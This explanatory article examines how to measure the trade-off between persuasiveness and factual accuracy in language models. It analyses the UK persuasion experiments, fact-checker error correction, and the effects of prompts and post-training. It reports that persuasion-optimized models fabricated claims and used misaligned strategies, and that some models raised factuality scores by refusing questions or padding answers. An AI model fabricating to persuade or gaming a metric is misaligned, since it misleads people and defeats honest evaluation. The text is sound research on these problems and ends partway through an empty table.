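# Measuring the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in language models

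## What a persuasion–accuracy frontier is

A persuasion–accuracy frontier compares AI systems on two measures: how far they move people's opinions, and how much of what they assert is true. Researchers test several systems, plot each as a point with persuasion on one axis and accuracy on the other, and identify the points that no other point beats on both. The method comes from multiobjective optimization, the study of choices in which progress toward one goal may set back another. According to *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018), this kind of comparison is called "Pareto" after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, though Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier.

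In the largest experiments on the subject, several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This could reflect a limit on all systems or just the systems researchers chose to test. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some definitions.

### Conditions and their two scores

A language model is a program that writes replies by predicting what text comes next, which it learned to do from large amounts of text. A prompt is the written instruction the model receives before or during a conversation. Post-training is any training after the initial training on text that shapes how the model behaves. A condition is one tested combination of model, prompt and post-training. GPT-4o with an instruction to tell stories is one condition, and the same GPT-4o with an instruction to present facts is another. Published figures often average over many prompts,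 and a point on the plot then represents a model and its post-training across all of those prompts.

Each condition has a persuasive effect, *P*, and an accuracy share, *A*. To measure *P*, researchers randomly assign participants either to talk with the model or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. *P* is the difference between the two groups' mean attitudes after treatment, on a 0–100 scale. *A* is the proportion of a conversation's checkable claims that a fact-checker rates above 50 on a 0–100 accuracy scale, averaged over conversations.

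Both scores are estimates from a sample. A standard error is how far such an estimate would typically be from the true value if researchers repeated the experiment many times with new participants.

### The UK experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the main source of data. It was published in *Science* in December 2025 and reports three survey experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The study's total of 76,977 counts participations (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 in the three experiments) by 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. In the treatment conversations, one of 19 language models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. These conversations lasted between two and ten turns, with an average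 of seven turns and nine minutes. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which were among the most advanced available in May 2025. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each one. Newer models have superseded all 19, so the results are better evidence of how persuasion and accuracy were related in those models than of how today's models would score.

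The standard errors in this study are small for survey research, but they still matter for this kind of plot. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points with a standard error of 0.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.0 to 12.6.

### Dominance, in an invented example

Suppose that researchers test three conditions and get these results. The numbers are made up.

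| Condition | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy share | Which condition dominates it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 90% | None |
| Y | 10 | 75% | None |
| Z | 8 | 70% | Y |

Y is both more persuasive and more accurate than Z, so Y dominates Z. Anyone who wants both persuasion and accuracy has no reason to choose Z while Y is available. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because Y moves attitudes by four more points but X has an accuracy share 15 percentage points higher. X and Y form the observed frontier.

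Plotting persuasion as something to maximize is a convention, and many people would want less persuasion. A regulator can still use the frontier to see how persuasive a system could be without making more false claims.

For the general case, let condition *i* have scores (*P*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ). Emmerich and Deutz state the definitions for quantities to be made as small as possible; with two quantities to be made large, the inequalities turn round. Condition *i* dominates condition *j* when

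*P*ᵢ ≥ *P*ⱼ and *A*ᵢ ≥ *A*ⱼ, and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

Let *T* be the set of tested conditions, and let *S* be the set of all conditions that anyone could create, tested or not. The observed frontier is the set of conditions in *T* that no other condition in *T* dominates. The attainable frontier is defined the same way for *S*, but researchers can't list every condition in *S* as they can for *T*. Both frontiers are specific to an audience, a group of topics and a way of scoring, because changing any of these moves the points.

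Dominance leaves some pairs unranked by design. As Emmerich and Deutz explain, it allows comparisons without any added information about preferences. Ranking X against Y requires someone to choose an exchange rate between accuracy and attitude change. If one percentage point of accuracy is worth *w* points of attitude change, then X scores 6 + 90*w* and Y scores 10 + 75*w*, so X scores higher when *w* exceeds about 0.27. Z scores 8 + 70*w*, which is below Y's score for any *w* of zero or more. A frontier is useful because it removes the options that nobody with these two goals should pick and makes the value judgment about the rest explicit.

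### Why the observed frontier always slopes downward

If one condition on the frontier is more persuasive than another, it must also be less accurate. If it were at least as accurate, it would dominate the other condition, which would then not be on the frontier. A line through the frontier conditions, from the least persuasive to the most, therefore always slopes down.

This argument holds however persuasion and accuracy are related in the data. Consider five invented conditions with (persuasion, accuracy) scores of (2, 60), (4, 68), (6, 75), (8, 86) and (9, 84). The two measures have a correlation of 0.98, but the frontier consists of the last two conditions and slopes downward from (8, 86) to (9, 84).

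Chance alone produces the same shape. Suppose 20 conditions have persuasive effects and accuracy shares that are unrelated, with no ties. If the conditions are ranked from most to least persuasive, a condition is on the frontier exactly when it is more accurate than every condition ranked above it. The condition in position *k* has a 1/*k* chance of this, because each of the top *k* conditions is equally likely to be the most accurate among them. The expected number of frontier conditions is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. A plot of 20 unrelated pairs of numbers will usually show a few points descending to the right, which a reader who expects a trade-off will probably mistake for one.

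A persuasion–accuracy frontier slopes downward unless it has only one pair of scores on it, which happens when a single condition leads on both measures. If the two measures are unrelated, the probability of this among 20 conditions is 1 in 20. Finding several points on the frontier therefore shows only that no tested condition came first on both, so the downward slope alone is not evidence of a trade-off.

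### Three claims that share the word "trade-off"

People who say that persuasion trades off against accuracy may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

One claim is that persuasiveness and accuracy are negatively correlated across the tested conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind across their most persuasive models and prompts, which they called only a "potential tradeoff". Such a correlation depends heavily on which conditions are tested. Among the open-source models that they gave identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A study of mostly such models could therefore find a positive correlation without contradicting theirs.

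A second kind of claim is that one specific intervention raises persuasion and lowers accuracy. This can be tested by randomly assigning participants to talk with the altered or unaltered model, so that the two groups differ only by chance. For example, the UK experiments tested reward-model selection, which generates several candidate replies and sends the one that a second model predicts will persuade most. Averaged over two Llama 3.1 models, this method raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the accuracy share by 2.22 percentage points.

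Such a result applies to the change the researchers made, and another change can have a different effect. On the same two models, supervised fine-tuning (here, post-training on example conversations that had proved persuasive) raised the accuracy share by 4.89 percentage points. Its estimated effect on persuasion was +0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tested both methods together. Adding the separate effects puts the combination about 2.6 points above the untreated models on persuasion and 2.7 percentage points above them on accuracy. This sum assumes that the effects do not interact. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant interaction on persuasion, but the assumption needs a separate check for accuracy. Even so, the sum is a reason not to conclude that persuasion in general reduces accuracy because one method did.

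The remaining claim is that, starting from some condition, no attainable system could improve on both measures. It is the only one of the three claims about the attainable frontier, and neither of the others implies it. An intervention can raise persuasion and lower accuracy in a model that was far from the attainable frontier, where some other intervention could have improved both. Such a limit can also exist without a negative correlation. In the five-condition example above, the two best conditions could be on the attainable frontier, and the correlation would still be 0.98.

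*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose researchers took part in the study, says that optimizing models for persuasion may make them less truthful. It also warns that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. One possible explanation it offers is that models making more and more claims eventually run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If that is right, there may be a real limit to how persuasive a model can be while staying accurate, but that limit would depend on how many relevant facts the model can find and verify on a topic. A model with better sources could then be more persuasive before its accuracy began to fall.

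### What tested conditions can establish

Every tested condition is attainable, so the true scores of the tested conditions give an inner bound on the attainable frontier. The frontier either passes through the best of these scores or lies further out, toward higher persuasion and higher accuracy. Testing more conditions can move this bound outward but never inward.

Suppose somebody tests a fourth condition, W, in the invented example and finds a persuasive effect of 11 points and an accuracy share of 92%. W dominates X, Y and Z, so the observed frontier shrinks to a single point and the apparent trade-off between persuasion and accuracy disappears. The earlier measurements were all correct, but they covered too few conditions. One condition like W is enough to refute a supposed limit, but no finite number of failures to find one proves that the limit exists. Support for a limit has to come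 from a well-tested explanation of why accuracy must fall as persuasion rises, or from a long and serious search that finds nothing better.

There is reason to think the search in the UK experiments was incomplete, because the reward model chose among 12 or 20 candidate replies that all came from the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the resulting gain in persuasion as probably a lower bound, since replies from different prompts would be more varied. They also selected for persuasion alone. Scoring candidates on accuracy as well might produce a different combination of persuasion and accuracy.

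A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), shows how an apparent trade-off can come from the choice of reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. When the reward depended only on the persuasive outcome, training substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. The study attributes this to a reward that favored strategies with larger belief shifts, whether or not those strategies were acceptable. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting point for training and a reward that took alignment into account could improve both alignment and persuasiveness, even in smaller models. Alignment in this sense is broader than the accuracy share, so these results do not belong on the same plot as the UK ones.

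The inner bound holds for the true scores of the tested conditions, but researchers only have estimates. A condition whose estimate is too high by luck is more likely to land on the observed frontier than one whose estimate is too low, so the plotted frontier can lie somewhat outside the true scores of the conditions on it, and possibly outside the attainable frontier. With standard errors of around half a point on persuasion, two conditions that differ by a few tenths of a point could easily swap places in a repeat of the experiment, and one could drop off the frontier.

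## Measuring accuracy with human and model fact-checkers

An estimated accuracy share can be wrong because of sampling error or because the fact-checker makes mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't remove those mistakes. Human fact-checkers are slow and expensive, so a study with hundreds of thousands of claims has to rely mostly on a model fact-checker. This is a language model, usually with web search, that rates the accuracy of claims. Researchers can then compare its ratings with human ratings on a small sample. Comparisons between conditions depend on how often the checker is wrong and whether it is wrong equally often in each condition.

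### From a message to an accuracy share

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to extract claims from the UK conversations and leave out anything very obvious. They also told it to keep the place, date, source and qualifications that belonged to each claim, so that a checker could judge the claim without seeing the conversation. The search-enabled version of GPT-4o then rated each claim and gave a short explanation and its sources.

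Suppose a model arguing for a new tram line sends this message, in which the city and all the facts are invented: "I understand the worry about cost. But when Norbridge opened its tram in 2015, car traffic in the centre fell by 20% within two years. The line also covers its running costs from fares, and in a 2021 survey 70% of residents wanted it extended."

The first sentence contains nothing to check. GPT-4o would probably extract three claims from the rest, one each about traffic, fares and the survey, and would replace "the line" with "Norbridge's tram line" so that the second claim made sense on its own. If the search-enabled model rates these claims 90, 35 and 55, and the rest of the conversation contains two more claims rated 80 and 20, then three of the five claims are above 50 and the conversation scores 60%.

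Three features of this procedure affect the accuracy share. The survey claim, scored 55, counts as much as the traffic claim, scored 90, although the checker was nearly undecided about the survey claim. GPT-4o processed one message at a time, so a claim that the persuading model repeats in a later message can count twice. Averaging over conversations gives each conversation the same weight, however many claims it contains. If one conversation has two claims, both accurate, and another has 18, of which nine are accurate, the accuracy share is 75%, but only 11 of the 20 claims (55%) are accurate. When conversations with more claims are less accurate, the accuracy share is higher than the proportion of all claims that are accurate.

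Over all the claims in the UK experiments, the mean rating was 77 and 81% of claims were above 50.

### Comparison with professional fact-checkers

To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers and gave them 198 messages. They chose messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims and from 0 to 100 in average accuracy. The professionals counted the claims in each message and rated their accuracy without using GPT-4o's list. The correlations were as follows.

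| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A with the model | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Checker B with the model | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B with the model | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Checker A with checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The last row, which compares the two professionals, is a baseline for the others. On accuracy, the model agreed with each professional at least as well as they agreed with each other. Their disagreement also limits how closely the model could match their average. If the two professionals are equally reliable and make independent errors, a correlation of 0.67 between them means that even a perfect checker would correlate with their average at only about 0.90. The model's correlation of 0.84 is not far below that.

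This is good evidence that the model can tell a mostly accurate message from a mostly inaccurate one, but weaker evidence about the accuracy share. If the model rated every claim 15 points lower than the professionals did, the correlation could be just as high, but every claim the professionals rated between 50 and 65 would count as inaccurate. The comparison also used average accuracy per message, so errors on individual claims could cancel out. Finally, the even spread from 0 to 100 makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among typical messages, where most claims were rated accurate.

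The most important limitation for a frontier is that all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation didn't test whether the checker was equally reliable on claims by GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the Llama models. A checker built on GPT-4o might be lenient toward GPT-4o because the two could make the same factual errors. Such leniency can't fully explain the ratings, since the checker rated the March 2025 version of GPT-4o much lower than the August 2024 version. But the validation doesn't rule out smaller differences in leniency between models.

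Participants' own reports provide a partial check on the claim counts. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed that they had learned a lot, and found the same relationship with persuasion when they used these answers instead of the counts. Participants can't provide a similar check on accuracy, because most had no way of knowing which claims were true.

### How checking errors change the results

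A checker can err by rejecting a true claim or by accepting a false one. Sensitivity is the proportion of true claims that the checker accepts, which here means rating them above 50. Specificity is the proportion of false claims that it rejects.

Suppose that a condition produces 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true, and that the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It accepts 630 of the true claims and, by mistake, 90 of the 300 false ones. The observed share is therefore 72%, close to the true share of 70%, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In general:

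observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives an equivalent form:

observed share = (1 − specificity) + *J* × true share, where *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*J* is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts false claims as often as true ones.

If the error rates are the same in every condition, the first term cancels when we subtract one observed share from another, so the observed difference is *J* times the true difference. In the example, *J* is 0.6. A second condition with a true share of 90% would have an observed share of 0.9 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 84%, so the observed gap between the conditions would be 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 20. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error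 rates to show that such a checker overstates true shares below 75% and understates those above it.

Errors of this kind don't change the order of the conditions. Dominance depends only on that order, so apart from sampling error, the same conditions would form the observed frontier. But the measured gaps in accuracy between them would be smaller than the real ones and harder to distinguish from chance. If the UK checker's error rates were the same in every condition, the real losses of accuracy were larger than the published ones.

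Error rates that differ between conditions can distort a comparison more than equal ones. Suppose 80% of the claims in each of two conditions are true, and the checker rejects 80% of the false claims in both. One condition makes general claims that are easy to look up, and the checker accepts 95% of the true ones. The other cites precise statistics from obscure reports. The checker often can't find the source and gives a low rating, so it accepts only 80% of the true claims.

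- General claims: 0.95 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%
- Obscure statistics: 0.80 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

The checker creates a 12-point gap between two equally accurate conditions. Even if the second condition were more accurate, with a true share of 85%, its observed share would be 71% and it would still appear worse.

This is a plausible worry about the information prompt, which instructs the model to persuade by presenting many facts and much evidence. In the third UK experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an accuracy share of 62% with this prompt and 78% with the others. If the true share was 80% in both cases and specificity was 80%, checking errors could explain the whole difference only if sensitivity was about 93% for the other prompts and 73% for the information prompt. The checker would then have rejected more than a quarter of the true claims made with the information prompt.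 An error rate that high is possible, but some real loss of accuracy seems more likely. The 2.22-point loss from reward-model selection is much less certain, because on the same assumptions a fall in sensitivity of less than three points could produce it.

### How often model fact-checkers are wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations rather than sensitivity and specificity, so estimating the likely size of these errors requires another source. HealthDay (2026) reported that in a study led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims and was right about 80% of the time, or 60% after an adjustment for guessing. If half of the claims were true, the adjusted figure equals *J*, and a checker this accurate would shrink a true gap of 20 points to 12.

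The researchers also gave ChatGPT the same question ten times, and for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Random errors like these don't cancel out, even over hundreds of thousands of claims. If 80% of 1,000 claims are true and a checker reverses one verdict in ten at random, it wrongly rejects 80 true claims and wrongly accepts only 20 false ones, so the measured share of true claims falls to 74%. Repeating each rating and taking the majority would reduce random reversals, but not mistakes that the checker makes every time.

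ChatGPT's performance on scientific claims may be a poor guide to how a search-enabled model performs on UK politics. A closer comparison is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which measured how well 15 models from DeepSeek, Meta, Google and OpenAI reproduced professional fact-checkers' verdicts on 18 years of claims. Some of the models had web search, and some were designed for more extensive reasoning. The paper concluded that models need curated context "even with reasoning and web search", as its full title puts it. Curated context is relevant, high-quality material that researchers select and supply to the model, whereas the UK checker had to find its own sources online.

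*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that the performance of model fact-checkers also varies significantly across topics and languages, and that tests using mainly English political claims may overstate it. The UK experiments assigned issues at random, so conditions within one experiment covered a similar mix of topics. This protects comparisons between conditions to some extent, but some conditions may still produce claims that are harder to check, because a prompt can change what kind of claim a model makes about the same topic.

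One checker can have quite different error rates for different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, had values of 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics the differences were smaller, and their confidence intervals included zero. Grading exam answers is a different task from checking political claims, so these values don't apply to the UK study. But they show that testing a checker on one model's output isn't enough to establish its accuracy on another's.

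In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual and compared them on a common benchmark. For long answers, changing the language model that judged the claims affected the results more than any of the training methods did. So did changing the source of evidence, or the number of supported claims an answer needed for full marks on completeness.

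### Correcting the share with human ratings

If researchers know a checker's error rates, they can solve the error formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from work on imperfect diagnostic tests. With an observed share of 72%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, it gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.70, the true share in the example above.

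In practice, researchers have to estimate the model's error rates from claims that both humans and the model have rated. They estimate sensitivity as the proportion of claims judged true by humans that the model accepts, and specificity as the proportion judged false by humans that the model rejects. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected share that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

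The human sample has to be fairly large. Suppose humans check 100 true and 100 false claims in the same example, and the model has rated so many claims that its own sampling error is negligible. The formula by Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either side of the corrected share. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 3,400 human-checked claims for one condition. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of checks needed by starting with a small pilot sample, such as ten claims of each kind, to decide whether checking more true or more false claims would narrow the interval faster. The calculation also assumes that human judgments are correct. Researchers using two professionals whose accuracy ratings correlated at only 0.67 would first need a way to settle disagreements.

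Lee and colleagues show that error rates estimated on one set of claims can be used to correct results for another set with a different proportion of true claims, provided that the checker's verdict depends only on whether a claim is true. If errors also depend on which model made the claim, using the same rates for every model can make comparisons between models less accurate. For example, the two conditions with equal true shares of 80% have observed shares of 80% and 68%. If researchers measure sensitivity (95%) and specificity (80%) on the first condition and apply them to both, the corrected shares are 80% and 64%. The false gap grows from 12 points to 16 because the correction divides it by *J*, which is 0.75.

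Fiedler found the same problem in simulations and in real data. In one simulation, the true difference between two models was 5 points, and the checker's *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both models with shared error rates gave a more biased comparison than leaving the ratings uncorrected. In the MMLU-Pro data, the true difference was positive, but a shared correction produced a confidently negative estimate. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference, with its uncertainty, before relying on a shared correction.

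Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the human ratings. It takes the share of claims that humans accept in a subsample, then adds the model's share in the full data minus its share in the subsample, multiplied by a weight that researchers choose to reduce uncertainty. If humans accept 75% of the subsample, and the model accepts 70% of the subsample and 68% of all claims, a weight of 1 gives an estimate of 73%. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method that used separate human ratings for each model was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the subsample doesn't resemble the full data.

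The 198 messages in the UK validation aren't enough for either method. They came from one model, and the researchers chose them to cover the full range of accuracy, so they aren't representative even of that model's messages. A correction for drawing a frontier would need human verdicts on a random sample of claims from each condition on the plot.

### Average ratings, shares and counts

Even with a perfect checker, researchers would still have to decide how to turn ratings into a score. The table gives results for the third UK experiment, with "other" meaning the average over the seven prompts besides the information prompt. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the proportion rated 50 or below. This is an approximation because it ignores any relationship between how many claims a conversation contains and how accurate they are.

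| Model | Prompt | Mean rating | Accuracy share | Claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims per conversation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other | 82.7 | 89.5% | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Information | 77.6 | 84.4% | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 75.3 | 82.0% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 66.6 | 72.2% | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Other | 73.5 | 78.3% | 9.4 | 2.0 |
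| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Information | 58.6 | 62.1% | 27.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 69.4 | 73.2% | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | Information | 46.4 | 44.9% | 35.3 | 19.4 |

Using the mean rating instead of the accuracy share makes little difference here. Both measures rank the eight conditions in the same order, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that their main accuracy results were substantively the same with either. The choice could matter more in other data. If a model made only vague claims, all rated about 55, its accuracy share would be 100% but its mean rating would be only about 55.

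The number of inaccurate claims can lead to different conclusions than the share of claims that are accurate. With the information prompt, the accuracy share of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell by only 5 points, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose more than fivefold because the model made many more claims overall. With that prompt, it also had a higher accuracy share than GPT-4.5 with other prompts, yet made slightly more inaccurate claims per conversation. The choice of measure can therefore change which conditions are on the observed frontier.

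The share is the better measure of whether a listener can trust a given claim, and the count is the better measure of how many false statements reach the public. But the count favors models that say little, even though a conversation with 20 true claims and two false ones may well leave a person better informed than one with a single true claim.

### Conversations without any claims

An accuracy share is undefined for a conversation with no checkable claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues left such conversations out. The sample sizes implied by their regression tables show how many. In the third experiment, with prompts other than the information prompt, they had claim counts for 15,663 conversations but accuracy scores for only 11,545, so they left out 4,118, or 26%. With the information prompt, they left out 7 of 2,232, or 0.3%. In the second experiment, they left out 33% of conversations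 with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o under other prompts and none under the information prompt.

The proportion of conversations without claims also varied by model. Across all prompts in the third experiment, it was 37% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 22% for GPT-4.5, 15% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 11% for Grok-3.

This weakens the comparison between prompts. Random assignment makes the full groups of conversations comparable, but not the subsets that contain a claim. Almost all conversations under the information prompt contain one, while those that do under the other prompts may be mostly about issues with plenty of statistics, or ones in which the participant asked for evidence. If claims in such conversations are unusually accurate or inaccurate, the published difference in accuracy between the prompts combines the effect of the prompt with a difference in the kind of conversation.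 The direction of this bias is unknown.

Scoring conversations that contain no claims would require choosing a value for them. Random assignment among eight prompts implies that an eighth of the conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o used the information prompt. If so, about 42% of its other conversations contained no claims. Three ways of treating the conversations without claims give very different results.

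| Treatment of conversations with no claims | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 84% |
| Scored as 100% accurate | about 94% | about 84% |
| Scored as 0% accurate | about 52% | about 84% |

Scoring conversations without factual claims as zero would make the information prompt appear to improve accuracy substantially. Amatya and colleagues used this scoring in their benchmark of long answers, where a user has asked for facts and an answer without any is a failure. It makes little sense for persuasive conversations, because a model that makes no factual claims hasn't misinformed anyone.

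Leaving cases out of a metric can inflate scores. Amatya and colleagues found that one model, trained with a method called KnowRL, declined to answer most of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its score rose because the metric excluded refusals. The same could happen on a persuasion–accuracy plot if a model learned to make only claims that were unlikely to be wrong, although many people would welcome that change.

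The number of inaccurate claims avoids this problem because it is zero for a conversation with no claims, so researchers can compare it across all conversations and keep the benefit of random assignment. Publishing the proportion of conversations without claims next to each accuracy share would also let readers see how much excluding those conversations could affect the share.

### True claims that mislead

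Rating claims one at a time can't show when a true claim supports a false conclusion. Suppose a model argues for more security cameras by saying that burglaries fell by 10% in towns that installed them. The claim deserves a high rating if the figure is correct, but if burglaries also fell by 10% in towns without cameras, a listener who concludes that the cameras worked has been misled. The UK extraction prompt preserved any qualifications in the message, but it couldn't supply the comparison that the message left out. The rating model also received each claim without the surrounding argument.

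The closest measurements, by Amatya and colleagues, concern relevance. The factuality metrics they examined credit any claim that the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to the question. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision (the proportion of claims that the evidence supports) fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that gave long answers. A model trained with one method, FactGRPO, which rewards supported claims, included irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote.

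True but irrelevant claims can also distort an accuracy share, even if they aren't misleading. If six of the ten claims in a conversation are accurate, adding ten true but irrelevant ones raises the share from 60% to 80% without correcting any of the errors. A developer who trained a model to be both persuasive and accurate by this measure could end up with one that pads its answers or carefully selects one-sided facts, and the new condition would appear to dominate the old one. To find out whether the model had really improved, researchers would have to give fact-checkers the whole conversation or test what participants believed about the facts afterwards.

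## How models, prompts and post-training moved both measures

The UK experiments varied which model participants talked to, what its prompt told it to do, and whether the researchers had adapted it for persuasion. Some changes raised persuasion and lowered accuracy, while others raised both. Whether a change is evidence of a trade-off depends partly on what the researchers controlled and what model developers had already decided.

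### How the researchers built the conditions

In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant one of ten political issues at random and assigned three quarters of participants to a persuasive conversation. For each of these conversations, they randomly chose one of 13 models, one of eight prompts, and whether to personalize it, which at this stage meant telling the model the participant's starting attitude and the reasons for it. Most of the control group chatted with a model about non-political topics, such as cats and dogs or homework. A further round of conversations, all with GPT-4o and on many more issues, provided training data for the next experiment.

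Ten of the 13 models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers gave these uniformly tuned models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. The other models in the three experiments were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two Qwen chat models. These developer-tuned models had been post-trained by their own developers, who used different methods that the researchers couldn't observe.

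The second experiment tested two methods of making a model more persuasive, supervised fine-tuning and reward-model selection, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A quarter of the conversations with each model used only supervised fine-tuning, a quarter used only reward-model selection, a quarter used both and a quarter used neither.

For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would be. They then used this reward model to choose among the Llama model's candidate replies at each turn. Selection doesn't alter the model that writes the replies, so in the second and third experiments the researchers also applied it to commercial models they couldn't fine-tune.

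Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but it doesn't show which feature of a condition caused an effect. Comparing two groups that differ only in reward-model selection isolates the effect of that method. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, however, differ in size, training data and post-training, so a difference in their results could come from any of these.

The table shows how the main changes affected both measures, with 95% confidence intervals. Intervals marked "about" are calculated from the published standard errors.

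| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in initial training, uniformly tuned models | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | +5.02 (2.34 to 7.75) |
| Alibaba's post-training instead of the uniform tuning, Qwen 72B | +2.4 (about 0.8 to 4.0) | +8.7 (about 5.9 to 11.4) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024, no reward-model selection | +3.15 (2.32 to 3.99) | −12.53 (about −13.9 to −11.1) |
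| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |
| Reward-model selection, Llama 3.1 | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |

### Larger models

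To estimate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models' scores with the amount of computation used in their initial training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Among models tuned the same way, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on both measures. The smallest Qwen model had a persuasive effect of 1.2 points and an accuracy share of 40%, compared with 8.7 points and 74% for the largest Llama model.

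Most of the gain in accuracy came among the smaller models. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model had an accuracy share of 71%, and the largest Llama model, which used about 100 times as much computation, reached 74%. Over the same range, the persuasive effect rose from 4.9 to 8.7 points. The average accuracy gain of 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation therefore probably overstates the gain for larger models.

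For developer-tuned models, the data don't show a reliable relationship between size and either measure. Tenfold more computation was associated with a change of +0.32 points in persuasion (−1.18 to 1.85) and −2.56 percentage points in accuracy (−9.80 to 4.54). These intervals are wide because there were few such models. Differences in post-training could also hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

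### What developers' own training changed

Two comparisons hold a model's size roughly constant and change its post-training. In one, the researchers tested the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with their uniform tuning and in Alibaba's own chat version. Alibaba's version did better on both measures, with a persuasive effect of 8.7 points compared with 6.3, and an accuracy share of 82% compared with 74%. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Because the uniform tuning was basic, this shows that a model with little post-training can have room to improve on both measures, but it doesn't show that a well-trained model has the same room.

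The other comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, where persuasion rose and accuracy fell. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, with an accuracy share 12.53 percentage points lower. The persuasion figure includes conversations with reward-model selection, while the accuracy figure matches the results for the models without it. The persuasion gain for those models is 3.15 points, so the two measures still moved in opposite directions.

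This is the largest loss of accuracy in the table, but its cause is the least clear. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the experiment does show the effect of replacing the older version with the newer one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, since the two versions are thought to be equal in scale. But OpenAI could have made many changes between August and March, and the change that made the model more persuasive may not be the one that made it less accurate. If so, OpenAI could in principle have kept one without the other.

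### The eight prompts

The prompts were based on theories of persuasion from psychology and political science. The table shows persuasion averaged over all the experiments, but the number of claims comes from the third experiment.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
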